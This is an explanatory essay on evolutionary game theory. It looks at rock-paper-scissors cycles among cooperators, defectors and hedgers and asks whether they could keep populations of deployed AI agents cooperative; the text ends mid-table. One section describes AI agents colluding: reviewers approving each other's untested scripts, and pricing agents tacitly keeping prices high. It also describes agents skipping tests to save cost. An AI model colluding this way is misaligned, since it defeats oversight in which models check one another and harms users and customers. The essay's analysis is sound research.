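# Rock-paper-scissors cycles among cooperators, defectors and hedgers, and whether they could keep deployed AI agents cooperative

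## The dilemma, the strategies and the question about AI agents

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out in a population whose members copy what succeeds. Some sets of strategies have no winner. In cyclic dominance, three or more strategies form a loop in which each displaces the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) lists examples from nature, including the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and competition between microbes. Theorists have described another such loop among three ways to treat a partner: always help, never help, or give up some payoff to find out what the partner does and then respond in kind. Helpers keep coming back in this loop, so it may explain how cooperation survives among competitors.

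The idea is relevant to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a software company runs twenty of them on shared work. One agent writes a script that cleans data, and another builds an analysis on it. The first agent uses tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for model use, to test the script, but the second agent gets the benefit. An agent that skips the tests therefore looks cheaper. The second agent can inspect the script before relying on it and respond to careless work by being careless in return, but the inspection uses tokens too. Every week the company retires its worst-scoring agents and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the best.

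The parts of this case already exist separately. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Agents earned currency for answering arithmetic questions. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. This roughly resembles how operators try out prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy the others. The experiment lacks the shared work, however, because its agents never dealt with one another.

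Some agent systems also include paid checking. One workflow in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) has a critic review an answer through an extra model call. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), an automated process evolved agent designs by score and price, and one of the resulting designs consults a judge only when its component models disagree. It costs 43% as much as a design that always called four strong models and a critic. Routine checks are an obvious expense to cut, though part of the saving may come from elsewhere in the design.

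After many weeks of copying, the careless agents may have taken over the company's population. Or the checkers may hold them back until checking looks like a waste of money. Trusting agents then outscore the checkers, and the careless agents return. If this cycle occurs, the competition that threatens cooperation would also keep restoring it. A developer could then perhaps rely on the cycle, or arrange for it, in addition to training each agent to behave well. The question is whether agents that a developer deploys, retrains and replaces meet the conditions for such a cycle.

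### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The standard model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, because R exceeds P. Modellers of repeated games usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

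A simpler version, the donation game, has only two numbers. A cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit B, while a defector gives up nothing and gives nothing. Nowak (2026) describes it as a simplified prisoner's dilemma in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*. With B = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets −1 while the defector gets 3. In the software company, c is the work of testing the script and B is the debugging that the colleague avoids.

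Defecting saves 1 in any single encounter. In a finite population, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators is slightly larger, because a cooperator cannot meet itself and so has one fewer cooperator to receive from than a defector does. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the gap as c + B/(N − 1) for a population of N agents that all meet each other. For twenty agents, the gap is about 1.16. It is the same whether cooperators are common or rare, so with only these two strategies, defectors always have the higher payoff.

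### Cooperators, defectors, hedgers and loners

A cooperator always pays c, and a defector never does. In *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2020) added the hedger, which pays a hedging cost α in each encounter to learn its partner's strategy, then cooperates with those who cooperate and defects against defectors. When two hedgers meet, both pay α and cooperate. The loner, an older fourth type, stays out of the game and takes a small fixed payoff σ, and its partner also gets σ. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert set σ above what two defectors earn and below what two cooperators earn, which here means between 0 and 2.

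These rules give the following payoffs in the donation game with B = 3 and c = 1. Each cell shows what the agent named in the row earns against the partner named in the column.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Hedger | Loner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | σ |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | σ |
| Hedger | 2 − α | −α | 2 − α | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ | σ |

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, explain why α should be more than zero with the example of an online buyer, who has to work out whether the goods are genuine and may also have to work out whether the reviews are. With AI agents, they note, a check may involve simulating the other agent's source code. They also charge a monitoring cost in every round to tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player has to know what its partner did. This strategy for repeated games cooperates in the first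 round and then repeats the partner's previous move. A hedger, unlike a tit-for-tat player, knows its partner's type before it makes any move.

It is also generous to assume that the hedger's fee buys certain knowledge of its partner. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, the breeding process rejected designs that checked a program by running it. The check caught nothing because wrong answers to that set of coding problems ran without errors. A hedger with a check like that would pay α and learn nothing about its partner.

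### Once round the loop

In a population of hedgers, everyone cooperates and, taking α = 0.2 as an illustration, earns 1.8. A cooperator that joins them earns 2, because hedgers cooperate with it and it doesn't lose 0.2 on checks, so cooperators spread. As cooperators replace hedgers, the only protection against defectors disappears. A defector in a population of cooperators earns 3 while the others earn 2, so defectors spread. As defectors run out of cooperators to exploit, their payoff falls towards 0.

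The step from defectors back to hedgers is less straightforward because a single hedger among defectors earns −0.2 while they earn 0. Payoff alone therefore doesn't let hedgers invade in the usual sense, which means starting out rare in a population that mostly follows another strategy and growing in share. But hedgers earn 1.8 when they meet each other, and defectors gain nothing from meeting hedgers. Once there are enough hedgers, they outscore the defectors and take over, which completes the cycle.

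Tit-for-tat can take the hedger's place in the cycle. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a population of tit-for-tat players resists a lone defector but can't keep out unconditional cooperators, who earn exactly as much and can therefore become more common by luck. If tit-for-tat also carries a complexity cost for being the more elaborate strategy, the unconditional cooperators earn more than tit-for-tat players. Once unconditional cooperators have become common, defectors spread.

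When loners take the hedger's place, the hard step becomes the return of cooperators. A single loner among defectors earns σ, which is more than 0, so loners can start to spread from one individual. But a single cooperator among loners earns only σ, the same as everyone else. Szabó and Hauert point out that cooperation can recover only if at least two cooperators are present.

### How strategies spread

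The cycle can occur without agents understanding the game, but it requires a rule that makes strategies with higher payoffs more common. Modellers use several such rules.

The replicator equation is the simplest to write down. It assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Let x be the share of agents that follow a strategy, π their average payoff, and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

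rate of change of x = x (π − π̄).

In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, the average payoff is 0.5 for cooperators, 1.5 for defectors and 1 for the whole population. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.25 per unit of time. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that the equation describes both individuals that reproduce in proportion to their payoff and individuals that imitate better performers with a probability proportional to what they expect to gain. In both cases, a strategy whose share has reached zero stays at zero.

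That equation leaves out chance, which matters a good deal among twenty agents. One way to include it is imitation by pairwise comparison. An agent looks at another agent, picked at random, and adopts its strategy with a probability that depends on how much better the other one scores. The common choice, called the Fermi rule, sets the probability at 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other agent's score minus the first agent's and β measures how strongly payoffs count. With β = 1, an agent copies one that earns a point more about 73% of the time and one that earns a point less about 27% of the time, so bad strategies sometimes spread. With β = 10 the better strategy nearly always wins the comparison, and with β = 0 the agent copies half the time regardless of payoffs.

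The Moran process comes from population genetics. At each step, one agent produces an identical copy of itself, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces another agent picked at random. Traulsen and Hauert liken the draw to a roulette wheel with wider fields for fitter agents. Because payoffs can be negative, such as −1, modellers first convert them into positive fitness values, for instance with an exponential function. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that the process, though described in terms of birth and death, amounts to a kind of imitation in which one member of a population of constant size replaces its strategy with another member's.

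Under rules like these, a finite population can end up with only one strategy, a state called fixation. This can happen by luck alone. In a population of twenty, a single newcomer whose strategy is neither better nor worse than the rest takes over with probability 1/20. Copying cannot undo fixation because no other strategy remains to copy. Undoing it requires mutation, the appearance of a strategy by random change or experiment. In Nowak's model, each individual has a fixed chance of choosing a random strategy instead of comparing itself with a role model. Pilgrim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the parent's prompt for every new agent, so each act of copying was also a mutation.

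Their replacement rule differs from all the textbook rules. It removes agents that fail, whereas the Moran process removes agents at random, and it gives each of the top five agents the same chance of becoming a parent. Real operators will have their own rules. Selection pressure is the broad term for whatever makes people or algorithms more likely to copy, keep or reinforce some agents than others.

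### What "cooperation survives" can mean

A statement that cyclic dominance sustains cooperation can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

A rock-paper-scissors cycle may mean only that each strategy can displace the one before it. Anyone can check this for each pair of strategies using a table of payoffs and a rule for how players copy strategies.

It may mean that the cycle persists, with all three strategies still present after a long time, whether in steady proportions or in recurring swings. The existence of a loop does not guarantee this. Even if the payoffs never change, the swings can grow wider until the last hedger vanishes. Defectors then take over from the cooperators, and the cycle ends unless mutation brings hedgers back.

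Or it may mean that average cooperation is high. A cycle could continue forever and still produce little cooperation if the population spent nine weeks in ten in mutual defection. Nowak describes something like this as a common pattern in the field, with cooperation repeatedly faltering and long periods of defection in between.

A population with hedgers benefits slightly less than its level of cooperation suggests. In the plain donation game, each act of cooperation adds B − c = 2 to the total payoff, so the average payoff is twice the share of cooperative acts. With hedgers present, the average falls by α times their share, because hedgers lose α by checking their partners. A population made up entirely of hedgers therefore earns only 1.8 per agent, even though it cooperates in every encounter.

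### Cooperation and collusion

The payoffs B and c cover only the two agents that meet, not the developer, the user or anyone else the agents affect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which systems of many agents go wrong. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people do not want them to. The classic case of collusion is firms jointly keeping prices above the competitive level at their customers' expense.

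Such firms need not talk to each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes tacit collusion as firms observing and matching each other's moves, which is close to what a hedger does. Two pricing agents follow the hedger's rule if they look up each other's prices, keep their own high while the other's stays high, and undercut when the other undercuts. The payoff table leaves out the customers, who pay the higher prices.

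The same can happen inside the software company. A reviewing agent that approves a colleague's untested script takes a small risk with its own score and saves the colleague from a rejection. If the colleague does the same in return, both are cooperators as the donation game defines them, and the company gets two untested scripts. Hammond and colleagues warn that several approaches to AI safety, including methods in which one model looks for faults in another, depend on AI systems not cooperating in this way. If the cycle works, it protects whatever kind of cooperation the payoffs describe, so a developer who hopes to use it has to know which kind that is.

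## Theory of the hedger cycle when every agent can meet every other

In a well-mixed population, an agent's average payoff depends only on how common each strategy is, so the hedger cycle is simple enough to work out by hand. Let C, D and H be the shares of cooperators, defectors and hedgers, which add up to 1 because there are no loners. A payoff table and the replicator equation then determine whether the population keeps cycling or comes to rest.

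### Hedgers who gain nothing from caution

Guo and colleagues, who introduced the hedger, used a simplified dilemma. Two cooperators who meet get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets b, which lies between 1 and 2.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector | b | 0 | 0 |
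| Hedger | 1 − α | −α | 1 − α |

The table shows the whole cycle when strategies are compared two at a time. Defectors outscore cooperators because b is more than 1. Cooperators outscore hedgers because they do not incur α. Among defectors, hedgers earn H − α on average while defectors earn 0, so hedgers grow once their share, H, exceeds α.

With all three present, however, the loop cannot last. Each entry in the hedger's row is α less than the cooperator's, so hedgers earn exactly α less than cooperators whatever the mix of strategies in the population. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of hedgers to cooperators therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). With α = 0.05, it halves about every 14 units of time. One unit is the time in which a strategy that earns one point above the average grows by a factor of about 2.7.

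Defectors may lose ground at first, because they earn less than cooperators as long as H is more than (b − 1) times C. If b is 1.5 and the population starts with as many hedgers as cooperators, this lasts for 14 units of time. After that, defectors keep gaining on cooperators, because the ratio of hedgers to cooperators only falls, and the population ends up all defectors.

A hedger learns nothing it can use. An agent that meets a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to give up any payoff for advance warning. The hedger does deprive the defector of b by refusing to cooperate, but this helps the cooperators against the defectors just as much as it helps the hedger, and the cooperators give up nothing for it. Guo and colleagues found lasting cycles in simulations on a grid, where agents meet only their neighbours. Their payoffs cannot produce such cycles in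 a well-mixed population.

### When exploitation costs something

In the donation game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses c, so a warning is worth having. The average payoffs are:

π(cooperator) = B(1 − D) − c

π(defector) = B × C

π(hedger) = (B − c)(1 − D) − α

Each average weights a row of the donation game's payoff table by the shares of the possible partners. Subtracting one payoff from another gives two short comparisons:

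π(cooperator) − π(hedger) = α − cD

π(cooperator) − π(defector) = BH − c

In the first line, a hedger loses α in every encounter and saves c whenever its partner is a defector, so hedging beats cooperating only if defectors make up more than α/c of the population. With c = 1 and α = 0.1, half the value used earlier to illustrate the loop, that threshold is 10%. In the second line, a defector saves c in every encounter but loses B whenever its partner is a hedger, so cooperating beats defecting if hedgers make up more than c/B of the population. With B = 3, that threshold is a third.

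These two thresholds drive the cycle. When defectors make up less than 10% of the population, cooperators outscore hedgers, and hedgers decline relative to them. Once hedgers fall below a third, defectors outscore cooperators. Defectors then spread past 10%, and hedgers outscore cooperators again. If hedgers recover to more than a third, cooperators outscore defectors, and the population returns to where it began.

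All three strategies earn the same if both thresholds hold exactly:

D = α/c, H = c/B, C = 1 − α/c − c/B

In the example, that means 10% defectors, 33% hedgers and 57% cooperators, with all three earning 1.7. Cooperators always cooperate and hedgers do so in nine out of ten encounters, so about 87% of all acts are cooperative. The three can balance like this only if α/c + c/B is less than 1, so here a check must cost less than about 0.67.

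The hedging cost determines the number of defectors at the balance point but has no effect on the number of hedgers. If the software company halved the cost of inspecting a script, the balance point would have the same share of inspectors but half as many careless agents.

### Why the balance does not hold

A balance point is useful only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, such as an unusually bad week for the hedgers. The standard test uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each share starts to change when one of the shares is slightly off balance. Two shares are enough, because the third is whatever remains. Differentiating the replicator equation at the balance point gives:

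| | Effect of slightly more defectors | Effect of slightly more hedgers |
|---|---|---|
| On the change in D | −cDH | −BD(1 − D) |
| On the change in H | cH(1 − H) | BDH |

The trace, which is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, is (B − c)DH. The determinant, which is the product of these two entries minus the product of the other two, is Bc × C × D × H. Disturbances grow when both are positive. B is always greater than c, so both are positive in every donation game that has a balance point, and that point is always unstable.

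The two entries in the trace are fairly intuitive if payoffs are measured relative to what cooperators earn. Extra hedgers lower the defectors' payoff, and so lower the population average that hedgers have to beat. An increase in hedgers therefore promotes a further increase, with a strength proportional to B. Extra defectors raise the hedgers' payoff, and so raise the average that defectors have to beat. This holds defectors back with a strength proportional to c, but the effect is weaker than the first.

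In the example, the trace is about 0.067 and the determinant about 0.057, so the population spirals outwards. Each turn around the balance point takes about 27 units of time and multiplies the deviation by 2.4. A deviation of one percentage point becomes almost six points after two turns. After that the approximation is no longer accurate, but the population is already far from balance.

The price of a check changes the speed of this process:

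| Hedging cost α | Defectors at balance | Cooperators at balance | Growth of a deviation per turn | Hedger share needed to invade defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 66% | 1.3 times | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 2.4 times | 5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 47% | 4.1 times | 10% |

When checks reduce a hedger's payoff only very slightly, the spiral slows but does not reverse. Each turn also takes longer, about 78 units of time at α = 0.01.

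The last column concerns the all-defect population, where the spiral ends. A lone cooperator or hedger earns less than the defectors around it, so this population is stable. It is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any agent that switches strategy alone does worse. Hedgers can escape only as a group. When they face only defectors and each other, they earn (B − c)H − α, which is positive once their share H exceeds α/(B − c), or 5% in the example. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, describe the general problem as an invasion barrier that several cooperators might have to overcome by arising at the same time.

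The swings widen until defectors take over with too few hedgers left to get over the barrier, and the cycle stops. Under the replicator equation, this happens from nearly any starting mix of the three strategies.

Some strategies that give up payoff to police others face no such barrier. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) studies excluders, who can give up some payoff to monitor the members of a group and expel the defectors. It proves that the replicator equation can then have a stable cycle, which passes close to populations made up of a single strategy, one after another. If monitoring takes no payoff but expulsion comes in later rounds, an unstable rest point appears between defectors and excluders, much like the hedgers' 5%. The speed of a response may therefore matter as well as the payoff given up to make it. A hedger responds before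 the first exchange but still faces a barrier, because it gives up payoff to identify a defector and then gains nothing from that defector.

### Tit-for-tat and rescue by mutation

The hedger's forerunner is tit-for-tat with a complexity cost α. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz studied the cycle in which it takes the hedger's place. They used the classic payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and assumed that each pair plays infinitely many rounds. Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round, which does not affect the average over infinitely many, so it earns P − α per round against defectors and R − α against everyone else. Replacing the four payoffs with 3, 2, 0 and −1 gives exactly the hedger's table for the donation game with B = 3 and c = 1.

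Toupo and colleagues found that if tit-for-tat costs nothing, the population almost always ends up as a mix of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, with no defectors. With any positive cost, defectors eventually take over. The donation game is similar. With α = 0, hedgers never earn less than cooperators, so selection no longer replaces hedgers with cooperators, the step that leaves the population open to defectors.

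The outward spiral cannot settle into a wide but regular swing. Such a swing would be a stable limit cycle, a closed loop that draws in nearby populations and has no other closed loops right beside it. Toupo and colleagues cite a theorem from a textbook by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund that rules out limit cycles under the replicator equation for any game with three strategies. Closed loops can exist in these games, but only nested inside one another without gaps, so every small disturbance moves the population to a different loop. The hedger's donation game has no closed loops, because its balance point pushes populations away.

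The theorem does not cover mutation. Toupo and colleagues added it in the most limited way they could, by letting one strategy sometimes turn into one other. When a fraction μ of tit-for-tat's copies come out as unconditional cooperators, for example, the share H of tit-for-tat players follows

rate of change of H = H(π(tit-for-tat) − π̄) − μHπ(tit-for-tat)

where π̄ is again the population average. This looks like a handicap for the only strategy that keeps defectors in check. Yet for some combinations of μ and α it produces a stable limit cycle. Three strategies allow six such one-way mutations, and Toupo and colleagues found stable cycles with every one of them. The population always moves in the same direction, from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors.

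The suitable combinations include values of μ and α arbitrarily close to zero, though not every pair of small values works. At one edge of the suitable range, the cycle shrinks to a point, which is a steady mix of all three strategies. At the other edge, the cycle meets an unstable rest point and disappears, after which defectors win. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that cycles exist near zero for any pattern of mutation, but they checked only a few patterns.

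These cycles can involve a lot of cooperation. In one run, 8% of the defectors' copies became unconditional cooperators, and playing tit-for-tat reduced an agent's payoff by 0.04 per round, just over 1% of the reward for mutual cooperation. Defectors were nearly absent for most of each cycle and returned in brief spikes.

Whether a population reaches such a cycle depends on its starting mix of strategies. Toupo and colleagues analyzed two of the six mutations in detail, and in both, a population of all or nearly all defectors remains stable alongside the cycle. If only tit-for-tat players mutate, a population without them produces no mutants. If defectors mutate into unconditional cooperators, the remaining defectors exploit them. In these cases, mutation can sustain a cycle but can't start one in a population that already defects.

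To get a population out of universal defection, mutation has to supply hedgers. The donation game gives a simple estimate of how many. Suppose that the population contains only defectors and hedgers, and that each defector turns into a hedger at rate m, whatever the payoffs. Then

rate of change of H = (1 − H)[(B − c)H² − αH + m]

If m is small, there is a resting state with a few hedgers, whom selection removes as fast as mutation supplies them. If m exceeds α²/(4(B − c)), the bracket is positive for every value of H, so hedgers keep increasing and the resting state disappears. In the running example, the threshold is 0.00125, or one defector in 800 becoming a hedger per unit of time. The threshold depends on the square of α, so cutting the cost of a check to a tenth lowers it by a factor of a hundred. Lower checking costs cannot stabilize the cycle by themselves, but they allow a much lower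 mutation rate to restart it.

In the software company, such a mutation would be a new version of an agent that happens to inspect its colleagues' scripts even though no successful agent does. A process that only slightly rewords careless agents' prompts might never produce such a version.

Toupo and colleagues also considered uniform mutation, in which every strategy can turn into either of the others with the same probability. In part of the range, the cycle is then the only stable outcome, and the population reaches it from any starting mix. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, give payoffs for a ten-round game in which tit-for-tat players lose 0.8 per encounter because their strategy is more complex. A tit-for-tat player earns 8.3 against a defector, while two defectors earn 10 each. The difference is the 0.8 deduction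 plus a loss of 0.9 in the first round. The game's payoffs imply that tit-for-tat players must make up about 10% of a population otherwise made up of defectors before they do better than the defectors.

Bladon and colleagues found two thresholds for the chance of mutating into each of the other strategies. Above about 0.0016, a steady mix of the three strategies becomes stable, but mostly-defecting populations stay as they are. Above about 0.005, where roughly one copy in a hundred mutates, the mostly-defecting state disappears and the steady mix is the only stable outcome. Mutation at this rate maintains cooperation by ending the cycle, at least in an infinitely large population.

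### Rescue by chance

All of these calculations assume a population so large that luck averages out. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) dropped that assumption and studied finite populations with the same three strategies, a complexity cost for tit-for-tat, and uniform mutation. The populations followed the same cycle, but they could spend almost all of their time at tit-for-tat, even though universal defection is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium.

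In a small population, hedgers can cross the 5% barrier by chance. Suppose the running example has twenty agents that copy each other by the Fermi rule with β = 1, and that scores are average payoffs per encounter. A single hedger among nineteen defectors earns −0.1 while they earn 0, but a defector that compares itself with the hedger still copies it almost half the time. If this happens once, there are two hedgers, and each meets the other in one encounter out of nineteen. Each then earns 2/19 − 0.1, which is slightly more than the defectors' 0.

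Overall, the single hedger has a 16% chance of taking over the population, against 5% for a neutral newcomer. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a smaller effect of the same kind for tit-for-tat. In a population of 100 defectors, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer. Unconditional cooperators can then replace tit-for-tat, even though it has no complexity cost in that model, because players sometimes defect by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players respond to a mistake with a long series of retaliations, which unconditional cooperators avoid.

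The other steps of the hedger cycle follow from the same rule. A cooperator among nineteen hedgers has a constant advantage of 0.1 and an 11% chance of taking over. A defector among nineteen cooperators has an advantage of 1.16 and a 69% chance of taking over. Of the reverse steps, only a hedger taking over from cooperators has a non-negligible chance, at 1.6%.

If mutations are rare, each new mutant's strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutation. Nearly all the time, then, every agent uses the same strategy, and the harder a strategy is to displace, the longer it lasts. When all mutations are equally likely, the twenty agents are all hedgers 54% of the time, all defectors 37% and all cooperators 9%. They therefore cooperate 63% of the time, whereas the same game leads an infinitely large population without mutation to permanent defection.

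That figure depends heavily on the details:

| Agents | Strength of selection β | Hedging cost α | Time as cooperators | Time as defectors | Time as hedgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 37% | 54% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.01 | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 3% | 76% | 21% |

A lower hedging cost increases cooperation because it makes hedgers harder to displace. When the cost is only 0.01, a cooperator gains so little by not checking that it takes over from hedgers hardly more often than a neutral newcomer would. A similar effect probably explains why the population in Imhof and colleagues' model stays at tit-for-tat for long periods. Tit-for-tat players gain a lot from each other over many rounds, which helps them displace defectors, while the complexity cost gives unconditional cooperators only a small advantage over tit-for-tat players.

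Stronger selection has the opposite effect. With β = 10, agents respond reliably to the 0.1 that a cooperator saves, so its chance of displacing hedgers rises from 11% to 63%. A hedger's chance of displacing defectors stays at about 14%, because another agent must still copy it once by chance. In this model, an operator that measures performance precisely and always copies the better agent would therefore get less cooperation than one whose choices are noisier.

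Larger populations also make it harder for cooperation to take hold. Among 200 agents, hedgers don't do better than defectors until there are eleven hedgers, so a single hedger needs a long run of luck, and its chance of taking over drops to 2.7%. In much larger populations the chance is negligible, and universal defection lasts practically forever unless mutations are frequent enough to supply many hedgers at once. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists population size, selection intensity, mutation rate and the ratio of benefit to cost among the settings that decide whether cooperation evolves in simulations of repeated games. A claim that the cycle sustains cooperation therefore means little unless it states these settings.

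When mutations are more frequent, chance can sustain swings that would otherwise die out. Bladon and colleagues studied conditions in which an infinitely large population would settle into a steady mix after a few shrinking swings. In a finite population, random copying keeps disturbing the mix, producing an irregular but lasting oscillation called a quasi-cycle. Its size relative to the population is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of players, but for some settings the swings remain large in populations of around 10,000. In simulations with 12,000 players, the typical swing lasted about 125 units of time.

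Bladon and colleagues therefore warn that someone who observes the population for much less than a full cycle may find that cooperators are consistently the most common type and conclude that cooperation has won. The software company could make the same mistake if it looked only at a few good weeks.

All of these results are for three strategies, and adding a fourth could change them. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing a model's strategies, and it begins with the same trio of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat. Bladon and colleagues extended their own model with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Two players using this strategy return to cooperation after a mistake, but one that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator receives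 the temptation payoff and keeps defecting.

Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators, so they can no longer spread among the conditional cooperators and allow defectors to return. The hedger lacks this defence because it never exploits an unconditional cooperator. According to earlier work cited by Bladon and colleagues, a population with very weak selection and no mutation may settle on either win-stay, lose-shift or universal defection, depending on the payoffs.

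## What makes any three-way cycle last or collapse

The hedger cycle spirals outwards until defectors take over, but other three-way cycles settle down or keep going. The outcome depends on how fast each step happens and, in a finite population, on how many agents there are and how often new strategies appear.

### Shrinking, neutral and growing swings

In terms borrowed from ecology, a strategy's prey is the strategy it displaces, and its predator is the strategy that displaces it. When one strategy fills nearly the whole population, its predator starts to spread while its prey keeps shrinking. The prey is due to dominate after the predator, so it must later regain whatever it loses now. If it shrinks at rate 3 for ten units of time and then grows at rate 1, it needs thirty units to recover, and the predator dominates in the meantime.

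*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) applies this theory to politics. Defenders of democratic institutions displace the disruptors who break their norms. A public that tolerates disruptors and resents confrontation displaces the defenders, and disruptors then displace that public. The defenders resemble hedgers, the disruptors resemble defectors, and the tolerant public resembles cooperators. Unlike hedgers, though, a few defenders can spread among disruptors without first reaching a minimum share.

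In a cycle like this, each strategy grows at one rate when it is rare among players of the strategy it beats, and shrinks at another when it is rare among players of the strategy that beats it. If the product of the three rates of decline exceeds the product of the three growth rates, the cycle is unstable and the swings get wider. If it is smaller, they die down. The hedger's donation game is always unstable, because a lone hedger among defectors loses α, which makes one of the three growth rates negative.

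*Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) uses a symmetric version in which the winner of each encounter gains 1 and the loser loses ε. If ε is less than 1, the population settles at a third of each strategy. If ε is exactly 1, the winner gains what the loser loses, and the swings keep whatever size they started with. These neutral orbits are the nested closed loops mentioned earlier, where nothing undoes a disturbance.

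If ε is more than 1, each strategy in turn nearly fills the population and then nearly disappears, a pattern called a heteroclinic cycle. By Topaz's condition, each period of dominance eventually lasts ε³ times as long as the same strategy's previous one, or 1.73 times as long when ε is 1.2. Every new period is long enough to shift the long-run average, so the average level of cooperation never settles and its measured value depends on when measurement stops.

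Topaz also considers what happens if the tolerant public and the disruptors can each spread among the other. There is then no full loop and the swings die down, but the defenders may vanish even though they still beat disruptors directly. For example, suppose defenders grow at rate 1 among disruptors and shrink at rate 1 among the public, while disruptors grow at rate 1 among the public. The defenders disappear once the public's growth rate among disruptors reaches 0.5. A test of checkers against only careless agents would not reveal this.

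### How mutation produces regular cycles

Mobilia then let every strategy turn into each of the other two at a rate μ. Near the balance point, selection widens the swings at a rate of (ε − 1)/6, while mutation pulls every share back towards a third at a rate of 3μ. The two effects cancel at

critical μ = (ε − 1)/18.

Above this mutation rate, the population settles into a steady mix. At lower rates above zero, it approaches a stable limit cycle. With ε = 1.225, the threshold is μ = 0.0125. At μ = 0.02 the swings die out, and at 0.01 they repeat about every ten units of time. At 0.001 each strategy still swings between nearly 0% and nearly 100% of the population, but much faster than it would without mutation, because mutants keep every strategy from becoming vanishingly rare.

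Szolnoki and colleagues give the threshold for a model with empty places:

critical μ = pq/(6(p + 3q)).

Here p is the rate at which a winner removes its victim and leaves the place empty, q is the rate at which agents copy themselves into empty places, and μ is again the rate of mutation into each of the other strategies. If p and q are both 1, the threshold is 1/24, or about 0.042. A winner can also replace its victim directly with a copy of itself, at a rate z that affects how fast the cycle turns but not the threshold. When all replacement is direct, p is zero and the orbits are neutral, so any nonzero mutation rate steadies the population.

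It is less clear how much the pattern of mutation matters. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) found stable cycles with every pattern they examined, though they could not prove that all patterns allow them. For patterns that leave equal shares as a rest point, the threshold is (ε − 1) divided by three times the number of one-way mutation paths. Six paths give Mobilia's formula, and two give (ε − 1)/6. The total amount of mutation at the threshold is therefore the same for all these patterns.

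Other mutation patterns can end the cycle. Paper normally displaces rock, but if paper mutates into rock often enough, the two can coexist and scissors dies out.

### How long a finite population keeps all three

Neutral orbits do not last in a finite population, as Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey showed in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2006). In their model, agents meet in random pairs, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself, at the same rate for all three pairings. These random replacements shift the population to slightly wider or narrower orbits until one strategy dies out. One of the remaining two strategies beats the other and soon takes over.

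A single replacement matters less in a larger population, so the wandering takes longer. On average, a population of N agents loses its first strategy after about 0.62N units of time, where each agent takes part in one contest per unit on average. Small swings take about 10.9 units each, which gives a rough idea of how many turns a population completes:

| Agents | Mean time to first loss | Turns of the cycle |
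|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1 |
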